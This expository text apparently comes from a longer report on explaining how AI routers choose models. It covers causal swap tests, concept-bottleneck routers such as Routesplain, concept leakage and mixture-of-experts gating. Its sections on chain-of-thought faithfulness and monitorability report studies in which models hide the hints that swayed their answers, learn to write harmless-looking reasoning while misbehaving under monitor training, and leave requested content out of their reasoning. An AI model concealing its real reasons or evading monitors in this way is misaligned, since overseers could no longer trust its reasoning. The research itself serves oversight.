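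It also helps to record A's lead over B, since a swap can have a large effect without changing the choice. If m is the original lead, mₖ the lead after swapping capsule k, and m₇ the lead after swapping all seven, then the share of the effect that comes with capsule k is

(m − mₖ) / (m − m₇)

Here are some invented results for the receipt:

| Source of the capsules | A's lead over B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
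| All seven from the receipt | 0.08 | A |
| Third capsule from another receipt | 0.07 | A |
| Third capsule from the chart | 0.03 | A |
| All seven from the chart | −0.02 | B |

The chart's third capsule accounts for half of the total effect (0.05 out of 0.10), although the router still chooses A. The capsule from another receipt accounts for only a tenth. This comparison is essential because any capsule from another input might disturb the calculation. A random change of the same size would be a useful second check.

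If swapping one capsule has no effect, another capsule may be compensating for it, so the experimenter should also swap capsules in pairs. If swapping all seven has no effect either, the estimates from past queries probably determine the decision. The test should cover all three of Cheng and Dong's training runs and match capsules by their effects, because their order can differ between runs.

Suppose the chart's third capsule consistently reduces A's lead by much more than another receipt's does. The router then uses some difference between receipts and charts in that capsule, which could be print, white margins or the wording of the question. Choosing pairs with similar margins and wording would rule out some of these. The engineer could also train a probe for print and shift the capsule only along the direction the probe reads. If A's lead stays the same, print may be as irrelevant to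 this router as brightness was to the toy one.

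## Whether written rationales are more faithful

A language model can also act as a router and write a rationale for its choice. Given the receipt, it might write "The image contains small print, and model A reads small print well" and then name model A. Unlike a capsule, this sentence makes a claim, so it can be true or false. How much the rationale explains the choice depends partly on whether the router writes it before or after choosing.

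### Before and after the decision

Each token that a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, so a rationale can influence which model the router names only if it comes before the name. A rationale that comes later can only report on the choice.

Such a report may be true, but it can also describe the wrong method. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. Asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as taught in school. That method does give 95, so the explanation looks right to anyone who can't see inside the model.

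A rationale written before the decision may not influence it either. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* cites several studies in which language models seemed to settle on an answer before writing their reasoning, and then used the text to justify it. The router might have named A regardless of what it wrote about the print.

Researchers can test whether written reasoning influences a model's answer by altering the text. Lanham and colleagues shortened the written reasoning of Claude models, reworded it and inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144, and still answers 12 after researchers delete that step. But this doesn't prove that the step had no influence in the original run.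 After the deletion, the model may have reached the answer by another route, just as the backup components took over in GPT-2-small.

### Hints that change the answer

In hint experiments, researchers give a model a question with a hint that should not affect its answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, they know the hint was one of its causes and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

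In an early version of this test, in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked B when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

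In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain is not a sign that the model disclosed the hint. When further training made models exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

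Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text. The table shows how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in these cases, according to two judging methods.

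| What the hint tells the model | Phrase search, then three AI judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
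| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The two columns differ because they measure slightly different things. The phrase search accepts any chain that contains wording such as "the professor said", and the three judges assess only the remaining chains. Claude Sonnet 4 instead assessed whether the chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes "The professor favours C, but let me work it out", produces a derivation and chooses C. The phrase search counts this as faithful. But if the professor's opinion changed the answer, the chain wrongly presents the derivation as the reason.

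The choice of method can change which model looks most faithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the phrase search and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Young's figure of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is not good evidence that models have become more open since Chen and colleagues' study, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model.

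Some of the missing acknowledgements may not be failures. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that switched to the wrong answer by chance would count as influenced. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to position A without adding any text, gives an idea of how often this happens. The models switched to that answer in only 186 of 5,976 runs. A similar number of chance switches would matter little for most hints, but it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases involving an earlier conversation. The models would then have acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining cases.

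Even with this correction, the models left out many real influences. Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. Models acknowledged hints about graders and stolen answers more often than hints from a professor or the earlier conversation. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a bad sign for routers, where an influence such as file size would look harmless.

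The final answer shown to the user may mention the hint even less often. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select one option, and a single-letter answer has no room for it. Either way, someone who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

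### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". It is not sufficient because a model can write a clear and sensible chain that leaves out what determined its answer, as in the hint experiments. A chain can also contain steps that the model did not follow. For example, a model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The 13 must have come from a calculation that the model did not write down.

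A written chain of reasoning is not necessary, because a model can often reach its answer without the steps it states. On some tasks, meaningless filler such as a row of dots improves accuracy, so part of the benefit of writing may come from the extra computation rather than the words. Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer by changing the model's internal states, which requires no written reasoning.

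They trace the problem partly to the way Transformers can follow several routes to an answer at once. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 as part of the eight times table and carry out a division. A written explanation presents one line of steps, so it tends to leave out the other routes.

A chain of thought can influence the answer and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish a causal chain, in which editing the steps changes the answer, from a faithful one.

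The hint experiments strongly support the claim that a chain of thought is not sufficient, since a single clear omission refutes the opposite view. They are less informative about how often ordinary reasoning misleads, because researchers designed the hints to create an influence that a model might omit, and the percentages cover only cases where the hint worked. Still, Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

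### When the model needs the text

One reply is that written reasoning deserves more trust when the model could not have done the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the structure of a Transformer. Information passes from lower layers to higher ones as the model processes each token. A result from a high layer can return to a low one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore use the text as working memory.

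The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers monitoring of written reasoning most effective against harms that require complex reasoning, such as long, carefully planned deception (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). A model that only has to copy a professor's answer doesn't need the text in the same way, so the hint experiments may understate how faithful written rationales are on harder tasks.

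Routing is usually closer to the professor's answer than to a long plan. LatentRouter chooses a model in a fraction of a millisecond without writing anything. A language model could probably also route the receipt without reasoning in words, so this argument gives little reason to trust its written rationale.

Another reply is that an incomplete record can still be useful for oversight. For example, a chain of thought that mentions a stolen answer key is reason enough to investigate, even if the model later presents its answer as honest work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence towards this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning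 can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

Suspicious reasoning in a chain of thought is therefore good evidence of misbehavior, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. That evidence is even weaker if developers train the model to satisfy the monitor. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models trained this way learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

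### Where the reasoning happens

Some researchers think the field should stop treating the text as the reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses. H1 is that multi-step reasoning happens mainly in a sequence of latent states, which the text only partly reflects. H2 is that it happens mainly in the text. H0, the null hypothesis, is that most of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

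The three hypotheses predict different results for the crossword problem from the previous section, where the last step is 30 + 40 = 70. Under H2, changing the written 30 to 50 should usually change the final answer to 90. Under H0, filler of equal length should work about as well as the written steps. Under H1, researchers should often find the 70 in the latent states before the model writes it, and altering those states should change the answer even when the text is incomplete or missing.

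Wang finds some support for all three. Filler preserves much of the benefit on some tasks, as H0 predicts. The support for H2 is strongest in systems that make the answer depend on the text, such as those where the model writes a program and a separate solver runs it. For H1, the evidence is that researchers can tell from internal states whether an intermediate answer will be correct before the model has finished writing it, and can improve reasoning without any written steps by adjusting a few latent features. Wang concludes that H1 should be the default working hypothesis, though not for every task.

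This evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Wang acknowledges that many of the experiments changed the amount of computation along with the text or the latent states, so they can't fully separate the hypotheses. Wang also cites how well models that reason in vectors do on search tasks, but controls by Aswal and colleagues cast doubt on this evidence. On their graph task, a model with fixed tokens in place of latent thoughts kept most of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning.

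If H1 is right, a written rationale describes a process that takes place elsewhere, and someone has to check it against that process. But this wouldn't make the latent states any easier to read.

### Stated reasons and actual driving

A stated reason is easier to check when it commits the system to a visible action. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, studied Alpamayo-R1-10B, a driving model that takes camera images and produces a written explanation and a planned path for the car. They ran it three times on each of 100 scenes, changing only the random seed, which gave 300 explanations, each paired with a path.

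In 37.9% of cases where the explanation described a stop, the planned path did not end in one. Explanations that described steering, such as keeping to the lane, always matched the path. Mayumu and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that draws the path handles sideways movement well but has no explicit way to commit to a speed. Their test may slightly exaggerate the problem because it requires the car to be almost stationary at the end of the predicted path, so a car that planned to stop slightly later would fail.

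They then blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of the picture. In 38 of 265 usable cases (14.3%), the path changed but the explanation stayed the same. They call these silent failures, because someone reading only the explanation would not notice that the car's behaviour had changed. Both changed in another 221 cases, which Mayumu and colleagues classify as faithful. That label is generous, because in 88 of the 100 scenes the explanation had already varied between runs on identical images, so the two outputs could easily change together without one explaining the other.

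Their headline figure, an overall fidelity of 42.5%, isn't a measure of faithfulness in the sense used here, because half of it measures whether the explanation named the objects that were in the scene. If the model overlooked a pedestrian, an explanation that doesn't mention the pedestrian may accurately describe how the model reached its decision, even though the decision was dangerous.

Contradictions between what a router writes and what it does are harder to find, because if it writes "so I choose model A", the software always calls model A. The silent failures do have an equivalent in routers. An experimenter could change something about the query and look for cases where the router switches models but gives the same kind of reason as before.

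### Routers that write out their reasons

Several recent routers reason in words before they choose. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building and comparing routers, includes one called Router-R1, whose prompt instructs a language model to reason before each call about why it needs outside information and which model is appropriate. The toolkit also contains a router that outputs the name of the chosen model with no reasoning.

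*Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents BoundaryRouter, which sends each question either to a language model that answers directly or to an agent, a slower system that can use tools and work in several steps. Both systems first answer a small set of questions, and BoundaryRouter stores their answers and how long they took, without marking which answers are correct. For a new question, it retrieves the most similar records. It is then prompted to report its thoughts, following a fixed list of criteria, before it chooses.

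Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that saw the same records but had to choose immediately. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reflect how often each version picked the right system. They cover only new questions, because the stored records came from the standard test set.

| Language model used as the router | Immediate choice | Criteria and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
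| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The scores rose for all three models, so the added instructions must have changed some decisions. But the second version added the criteria, a request to reason, and more computation before the choice, and any of these could have produced the improvement. Even if the written reasoning helped, it might not fully explain the choice.

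Wang and colleagues don't test whether BoundaryRouter's written reasons are its real ones, and no published study appears to have done so for any router of this kind. *Routesplain*, a router for software tasks, is designed to give faithful rationales by a different method, which bases the choice on named concepts. *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to expect omissions from written rationales. It examined language models that recommend a set of models in response to users' feedback. Without feedback, a neutral router would recommend all the candidates or none, but the router studied often returned a consistent selection, which suggests that it had default preferences nobody had stated. A rationale about the query could easily leave out such a preference.

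A hint experiment would suit BoundaryRouter. Suppose it sends a question to the agent and writes that the question needs several steps. An experimenter could raise the agent's recorded times from 40 seconds to 400 and rerun it with everything else unchanged. If BoundaryRouter then chose the direct answer and wrote that "the question is simple", the recorded time would have changed the decision without appearing in the reason. The experimenter would need to repeat both runs several times to rule out the chance switches that complicate Young's results.

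To test the written reasoning separately, an experimenter could replace "needs several steps" with "needs one fact" just before BoundaryRouter names its choice. If it still chose the agent in nearly every case, the original sentence probably had little influence. If its choice changed to match the edit, the sentence would pass the causal test, but the experiment with the recorded times would still be needed to look for omissions.

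### Written reasoning in late 2026

The argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning now applies to fewer tasks. In AISI tests described by 潘, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models' limit was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better basic training and some design changes, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

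Models are also gaining more control over what they write. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being instructed to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

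## Routers that decide through named concepts

A written rationale can leave out the real reason for a choice because the router may use information it never writes down. A concept bottleneck is designed to prevent this. The system first converts the input into values for a fixed list of named concepts, such as "dense text" or "bar chart", and then decides from those values alone.

### The concept bottleneck

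The design takes its name from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though they note that others had built similar systems before. They write the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first network, g, predicts the concepts from the input x, and the second, f, predicts the result from the concepts. For knee X-rays, g predicted ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and f predicted how severe the arthritis was. For photographs of birds, g predicted 112 attributes such as wing colour, and f classified the bird as one of 200 species.

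This meets part of the requirement for faithfulness, because f must give the same answer for any two inputs with the same concept values. In a router built this way, the size of the receipt's image file could affect the choice only by changing a concept value, so a list of the values includes everything that influenced the second step. People can also change a value and rerun f. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted signs with a radiologist's readings, the typical error fell from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

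The guarantee no longer holds if information can also reach f by another route. Koh and colleagues warn that with such a side channel, nobody can cleanly change a single concept, because the side channel may carry the same information. LatentRouter's estimate from past queries would be such a side channel, even if every capsule could be named.

How much accuracy the bottleneck costs depends on the task and on the training:

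| Training | X-ray error (grades) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| f and g separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| f and g together | 0.418 | 19.9% |

In separate training, f learns from the true concept values. In joint training, g can adjust its concept values to help f. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on birds but can change what the values mean.

### How Routesplain works

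Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Routesplain*, apply the design to routing questions about software. Their concepts are the task, the subject area, the code libraries involved, the programming language, the natural language and three measures of complexity. They train two small networks separately:

ĥ = arg min Σᵢ L(h(xⁱ), cⁱ)

ĝ = arg min Σᵢ [L(g(cⁱ), yⁱ) + λ g(cⁱ) · cost(xⁱ)]

Here h predicts the concepts and g chooses the model, which differs from Koh and colleagues' notation. For training example i, xⁱ is the query's embedding, cⁱ is the true concept values, and yⁱ records which models answered correctly. L is a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. The last term multiplies each model's predicted suitability by its cost, so g learns to score expensive models lower. Because the cost weight λ is used in training, an operator who wants to change it must retrain the router,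 which takes about a minute on one processor.

Štorek and colleagues used 38,685 examples from eight tasks, including completing and repairing code, predicting a program's output, and answering computer science questions in 29 languages. The router chose among 16 models. They compared it with an unrestricted router at 20 values of λ. The unrestricted router is a similar network that chooses directly from the embedding. The table shows how often the chosen model answered correctly (in %) at six of the λ values.

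| λ | Routesplain | Unrestricted router |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.27 | 63.46 |
| 0.1 | 62.10 | 62.71 |
| 0.3 | 61.20 | 61.94 |
| 0.4 | 60.54 | 61.46 |
| 1 | 58.58 | 58.61 |
| 3 | 55.45 | 54.32 |

The unrestricted router was significantly better at 0, 0.3 and 0.4, although at 0.3 one of the two statistical tests narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). Routesplain was significantly better only at 3, which is weak evidence because chance would produce about one such difference in 20 comparisons. The unrestricted router's lead is more convincing because it was ahead at every value from 0 to 0.7. The paper's claim that Routesplain "equals or surpasses all black-box baselines" is therefore slightly too strong. But the loss is small, and Routesplain kept most of the benefit of routing, since the best single model scored below 54%.

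### Changing the concepts

Štorek and colleagues tested the concepts in two ways. In one test, they removed each group of concepts and retrained the router. In the other, they kept the trained router but replaced its predictions for one group with the true values. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Concept group | Removed, λ = 0 | Removed, λ = 4 | True values, λ = 0 | True values, λ = 4 |
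|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.00 | −0.50 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Subject area | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Libraries | −0.58 | −1.42 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Natural language | −0.16 | −1.27 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Programming language | −1.84 | −2.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Complexity | −0.82 | −5.55 | +4.05 | +3.04 |

Removing the programming language lowers accuracy, so the router uses it. Supplying the true language changes nothing, mainly because the first network already predicts it with 99.9% accuracy. Complexity is much harder to predict, with an average error of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

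In a third experiment, Štorek and colleagues made up 1,000 sets of concept values for each of five pairs of programming languages, such as PHP and Rust, and switched only the language. The router became 37 percentage points more likely to choose one of the three models that were best at the new language. For example, switching to PHP favoured Llama models, which solved over 93% of the PHP problems.

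This test is easy because each input already has a name, but it covers only the second network. Invented values may also include combinations no real query would produce. For instance, the complexity for all models must lie between the complexity for reasoning models and that for the rest, and values drawn independently would often break this rule.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

Routesplain's second network has a hidden layer of 176 unlabelled units. A user who learns that the router sent a query to o3 on the basis of "Rust, code completion, complexity 0.6" still doesn't know whether Rust, the complexity or both decided it. An engineer can find out by changing one concept's value at a time.

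The first network is no easier to read. If it wrongly labels a query "cryptography", the concept values don't show which words caused the mistake. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CLARITY, a text model that selects phrases from the input, maps them to concepts and predicts from the concepts alone. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) replaces the neural encoder with regular expressions, text patterns that anyone can check against a query.

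Complexity is the least satisfactory of Routesplain's concepts. Štorek and colleagues define it as the fraction of models that failed on the query, calculated for reasoning models, for other models and for all 16. These are the same results that the second network has to predict. If the true values are 0 for reasoning models and 1 for the others, for example, every reasoning model answered correctly and the router only has to pick one of them. The gain of 3 to 4 points from true complexity labels therefore comes partly from telling the router how the models did on the test query, and a better analysis of the query might not achieve the same gain. For code generation, Štorek and colleagues tried measures such as the number of lines of code instead, but found no improvement.

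"Complexity 0.9" means that the router expects nine in ten models to fail. This correctly reports an input to the decision, but it is a forecast about models, so the user may still want to know what makes the query hard. The value for the same query would also change if the operator added several stronger models to the pool.

Complexity can also hide the influence of other concepts. Cheaper models often fail on questions in Wolof, so those questions will tend to have high complexity. An auditor who changed only the natural-language concept from Wolof to English would miss any effect that Wolof has on the choice through complexity. Translating the question and running it again would capture both that effect and the direct effect of the language.

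### Concept leakage

A concept value can also carry information unrelated to its name. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose a router has one concept, "dense text", and joint training has led the first network to encode the image's file size in the decimals of that concept's value.

| Query | Predicted "dense text" | Rounded | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt, large file | 0.98 | Yes | A |
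| Receipt, small file | 0.80 | Yes | B |
| Beach photograph, large file | 0.20 | No | A |
| Beach photograph, small file | 0.02 | No | B |

The concept predictions are correct in all four cases, and the choice depends only on the concept value. But the explanation "the router chose A because the image contains dense text" is false, because the second network responds to the file size.

A similar fault could be dangerous in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among those features. During training, the system may learn to encode the spread in its value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would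 then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the correction.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the correct result y:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the result. If the four queries above are equally common and the choices shown are correct, the true concept gives no information about which model is best, while the predicted value fully determines it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second score measures how much more information the predicted concepts give about one another than the true ones do.

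Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every result right. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made no difference to the first model but lowered the second's accuracy by 67 points, because the second model depended on information that the true values don't contain. It had been trained with less weight on getting the concepts right. But a model that stays accurate after this replacement may still have leakage.

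Other detection methods follow the same principle. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the result. It illustrates the problem using a model in which the name of a basketball team is hidden in the concept "young". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-based measure, tested mainly on synthetic data.

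A low leakage score doesn't by itself show that a model decides through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage (0.002, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others) scored that low because it predicted the result from the image rather than from its concepts.

The most reliable way to reduce leakage is to train the two networks separately and round each concept to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in models built this way. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc version of the information bottleneck, a general method that compresses a representation until it contains only information about its target.

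Routesplain meets the first condition. Its second network learns from true concept values, so training doesn't reward it for using information hidden in the decimals. But complexity can't be a yes-or-no value. If the router also passes on its other predictions unrounded, a query with a 0.95 probability of being Rust might go to a different model from one with 0.60. Leakage is probably small, but Štorek and colleagues report no score for it.

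### Is some leakage acceptable?

Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares two models trained to identify birds with only 22 named concepts. A strict bottleneck was right 47.6% of the time, while a hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time. Correcting the hybrid's concepts was still an effective way to improve its predictions.

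The second result depended on an extra training loss, which penalises errors that remain after the true concepts replace the predicted ones. This encourages the model to use the unnamed numbers only for information that the named concepts don't carry. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign.

To check whether the hybrid used concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

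This is good evidence that the hybrid remains easy to correct, but weaker evidence that its concepts explain its decisions. Hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a strict model can't account for everything relevant to the task if its list of concepts is incomplete. That is true, but a strict model's concepts do account for everything that influenced its decision. An auditor looking for an undisclosed influence therefore has reason to prefer the strict model, even though an engineer may prefer the hybrid for its accuracy.

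### IRT-Router and TagRouter

Two other routers published in 2025 also aim to be interpretable, with different kinds of named quantity. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, borrow item response theory, which psychologists use to measure test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions. The simpler of their two versions predicts the chance that model j answers query i correctly as

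P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ · θⱼ + bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is a list of 25 abilities, aᵢ is how much the query draws on each, and bᵢ is the query's difficulty. The router scored 80.7% on its test queries at about a thirtieth of the cost of always using GPT-4o, which scored 77.5%.

Difficulty has a clear role in this formula, but the 25 abilities have no names. As with LatentRouter's capsules, an engineer could mix them and adjust aᵢ to match without changing any prediction. The second version names its abilities in advance, and a language model decides which ones each group of training queries needs.

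Song and colleagues offer little evidence that these quantities mean what their names suggest. They show two mathematics problems whose estimated difficulty matches the official level, and a larger Llama model that scores at least as high as a smaller one on all 25 abilities. They also report that their router sent 80% of the hardest queries to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest to a cheaper Qwen model. This division is sensible, but a single difficulty rating could produce much the same pattern.

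Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TagRouter*, describe queries with tags instead. A language model generated 14,352 different tags for a set of user queries, and the researchers merged these into 1,601. Each model has a score for each tag, based on how often its answers to queries with that tag won, tied or lost against those of the largest model. The router adds up the scores:

choice = arg max over models M of Σₜ score(M, t)

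Suppose a query has the tags "receipt" and "translation", and the router adds up each model's scores for them. In this invented example, model A scores 0.4 for "receipt" and −0.1 for "translation", a total of 0.3. Model B scores 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.4, so the router picks B. Without the "translation" tag, it would have picked A. Unlike Routesplain's second network, this sum shows exactly how much each tag contributed.

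In tests with two models, TagRouter's answers were at least as good as the larger model's for 83.6% of queries, compared with 78.8% for always using the larger model and 81.8% for the best existing router. Štorek and colleagues object that such a large and open set of tags makes routing decisions less faithful and harder to correct. The objection about correction is fair, since a user may not know which of 1,601 tags to change. The objection about faithfulness is less convincing, because the tags and their scores fully determine the comparison, however many tags there are. But they don't explain why the language model chose those tags.

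### What a bottleneck might lose on images

All three routers handle text. For pictures, Cheng and Dong argue that captions, transcripts of printed text and predefined labels can be costly to produce, incomplete, and insufficient when the relevant information is mainly visual. They support this with earlier research on reasoning and image representation, not with a routing experiment. None of the routers they compare with LatentRouter uses captions or named concepts. Their test without the benchmarks' coarse labels shows that those labels added little to the image and text embeddings, but it does not measure how well a router could do with concepts alone.

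The objection about cost applies mainly to captions. A router like Routesplain predicts its concepts directly from an embedding, so it needs no captions in use. Routesplain processed 3,869 queries in under 10 milliseconds, not counting the time to compute the embeddings. Someone would still have to label the training pictures, although the benchmarks already sort their questions into broad types.

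The more serious problem is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. The X-ray results suggest that a bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy when experts already know which features matter, and the bird results show that it can reduce accuracy a great deal when they don't. Routing may be closer to the X-ray task in one respect, because LatentRouter gained most on printed text, charts and mathematics, which are easy to name. But choosing between two models that both read print well might depend on blur, handwriting or an unusual layout, and a short list could leave these out.

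LatentRouter leads the strongest single model on MMR-Bench by only 0.034. If a concept-based router scored about 0.012 below LatentRouter, a drop equal to Routesplain's largest significant one, it would still beat every competitor that Cheng and Dong tested there. A drop three times as large would remove the benefit of routing. To find out which is more likely, an experimenter could label a few thousand MMR-Bench pictures for features such as print density, chart type and blur, train a strict bottleneck on those labels, and add concepts until the score stopped rising.

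## Explaining expert choice inside a network

Routesplain named its concepts before training. Researchers can also train a router without named concepts and look for nameable features in its latent states afterwards. They have done this mostly for mixture-of-experts models, in which an internal router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. These internal routers do much simpler arithmetic than LatentRouter, so they are an easier test of the approach.

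### How an internal router selects experts

When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies the token's latent state x by a learned list of weights wᵢ for each expert and adds up the products. Softmax then turns these scores into shares:

hᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x

gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x))

Only the k experts with the largest shares process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share:

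y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), over the k selected experts

If four experts have invented scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each layer has 32 experts and uses four per token. OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model, uses eight of 64. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use, because the router may otherwise send almost all tokens to the same few experts.

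Because each score is a weighted sum, researchers can work out exactly which part of the state can affect the choice. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits the state into a part that lies along the router's weight lists and a remainder at right angles to all of them, which adds nothing to any score. For the earlier toy router, which subtracted one number from another, the state (4, 3) splits into (0.5, −0.5), which determines the choice, and (3.5, 3.5), which holds the brightness and has no effect. A state in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 numbers, but with 32 experts the part that can affect the choice has at most 32 independent directions, and the split doesn't show what those directions represent.

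### Splitting a latent state into features

A network can store more features than a state has numbers if it gives each feature a direction instead of a number of its own. This works as long as few features are active at once, but it means that a single number rarely has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the features:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

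The first step calculates an activation for every feature in a large dictionary and sets all but the largest few to zero. The second step rebuilds the state by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts both tables of weights and the offsets b and c to make the rebuilt state x̂ as close as possible to x. The state for "cumin" in a recipe might be rebuilt as 3.1 times one feature plus 1.4 times another. Someone might then look up other texts that activate these features and name the features "spices" and "lists of ingredients".

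*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes expert choice using such features. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active per token. The one for OLMoE has 32,768, of which 32 are active per token.

### From features to a description

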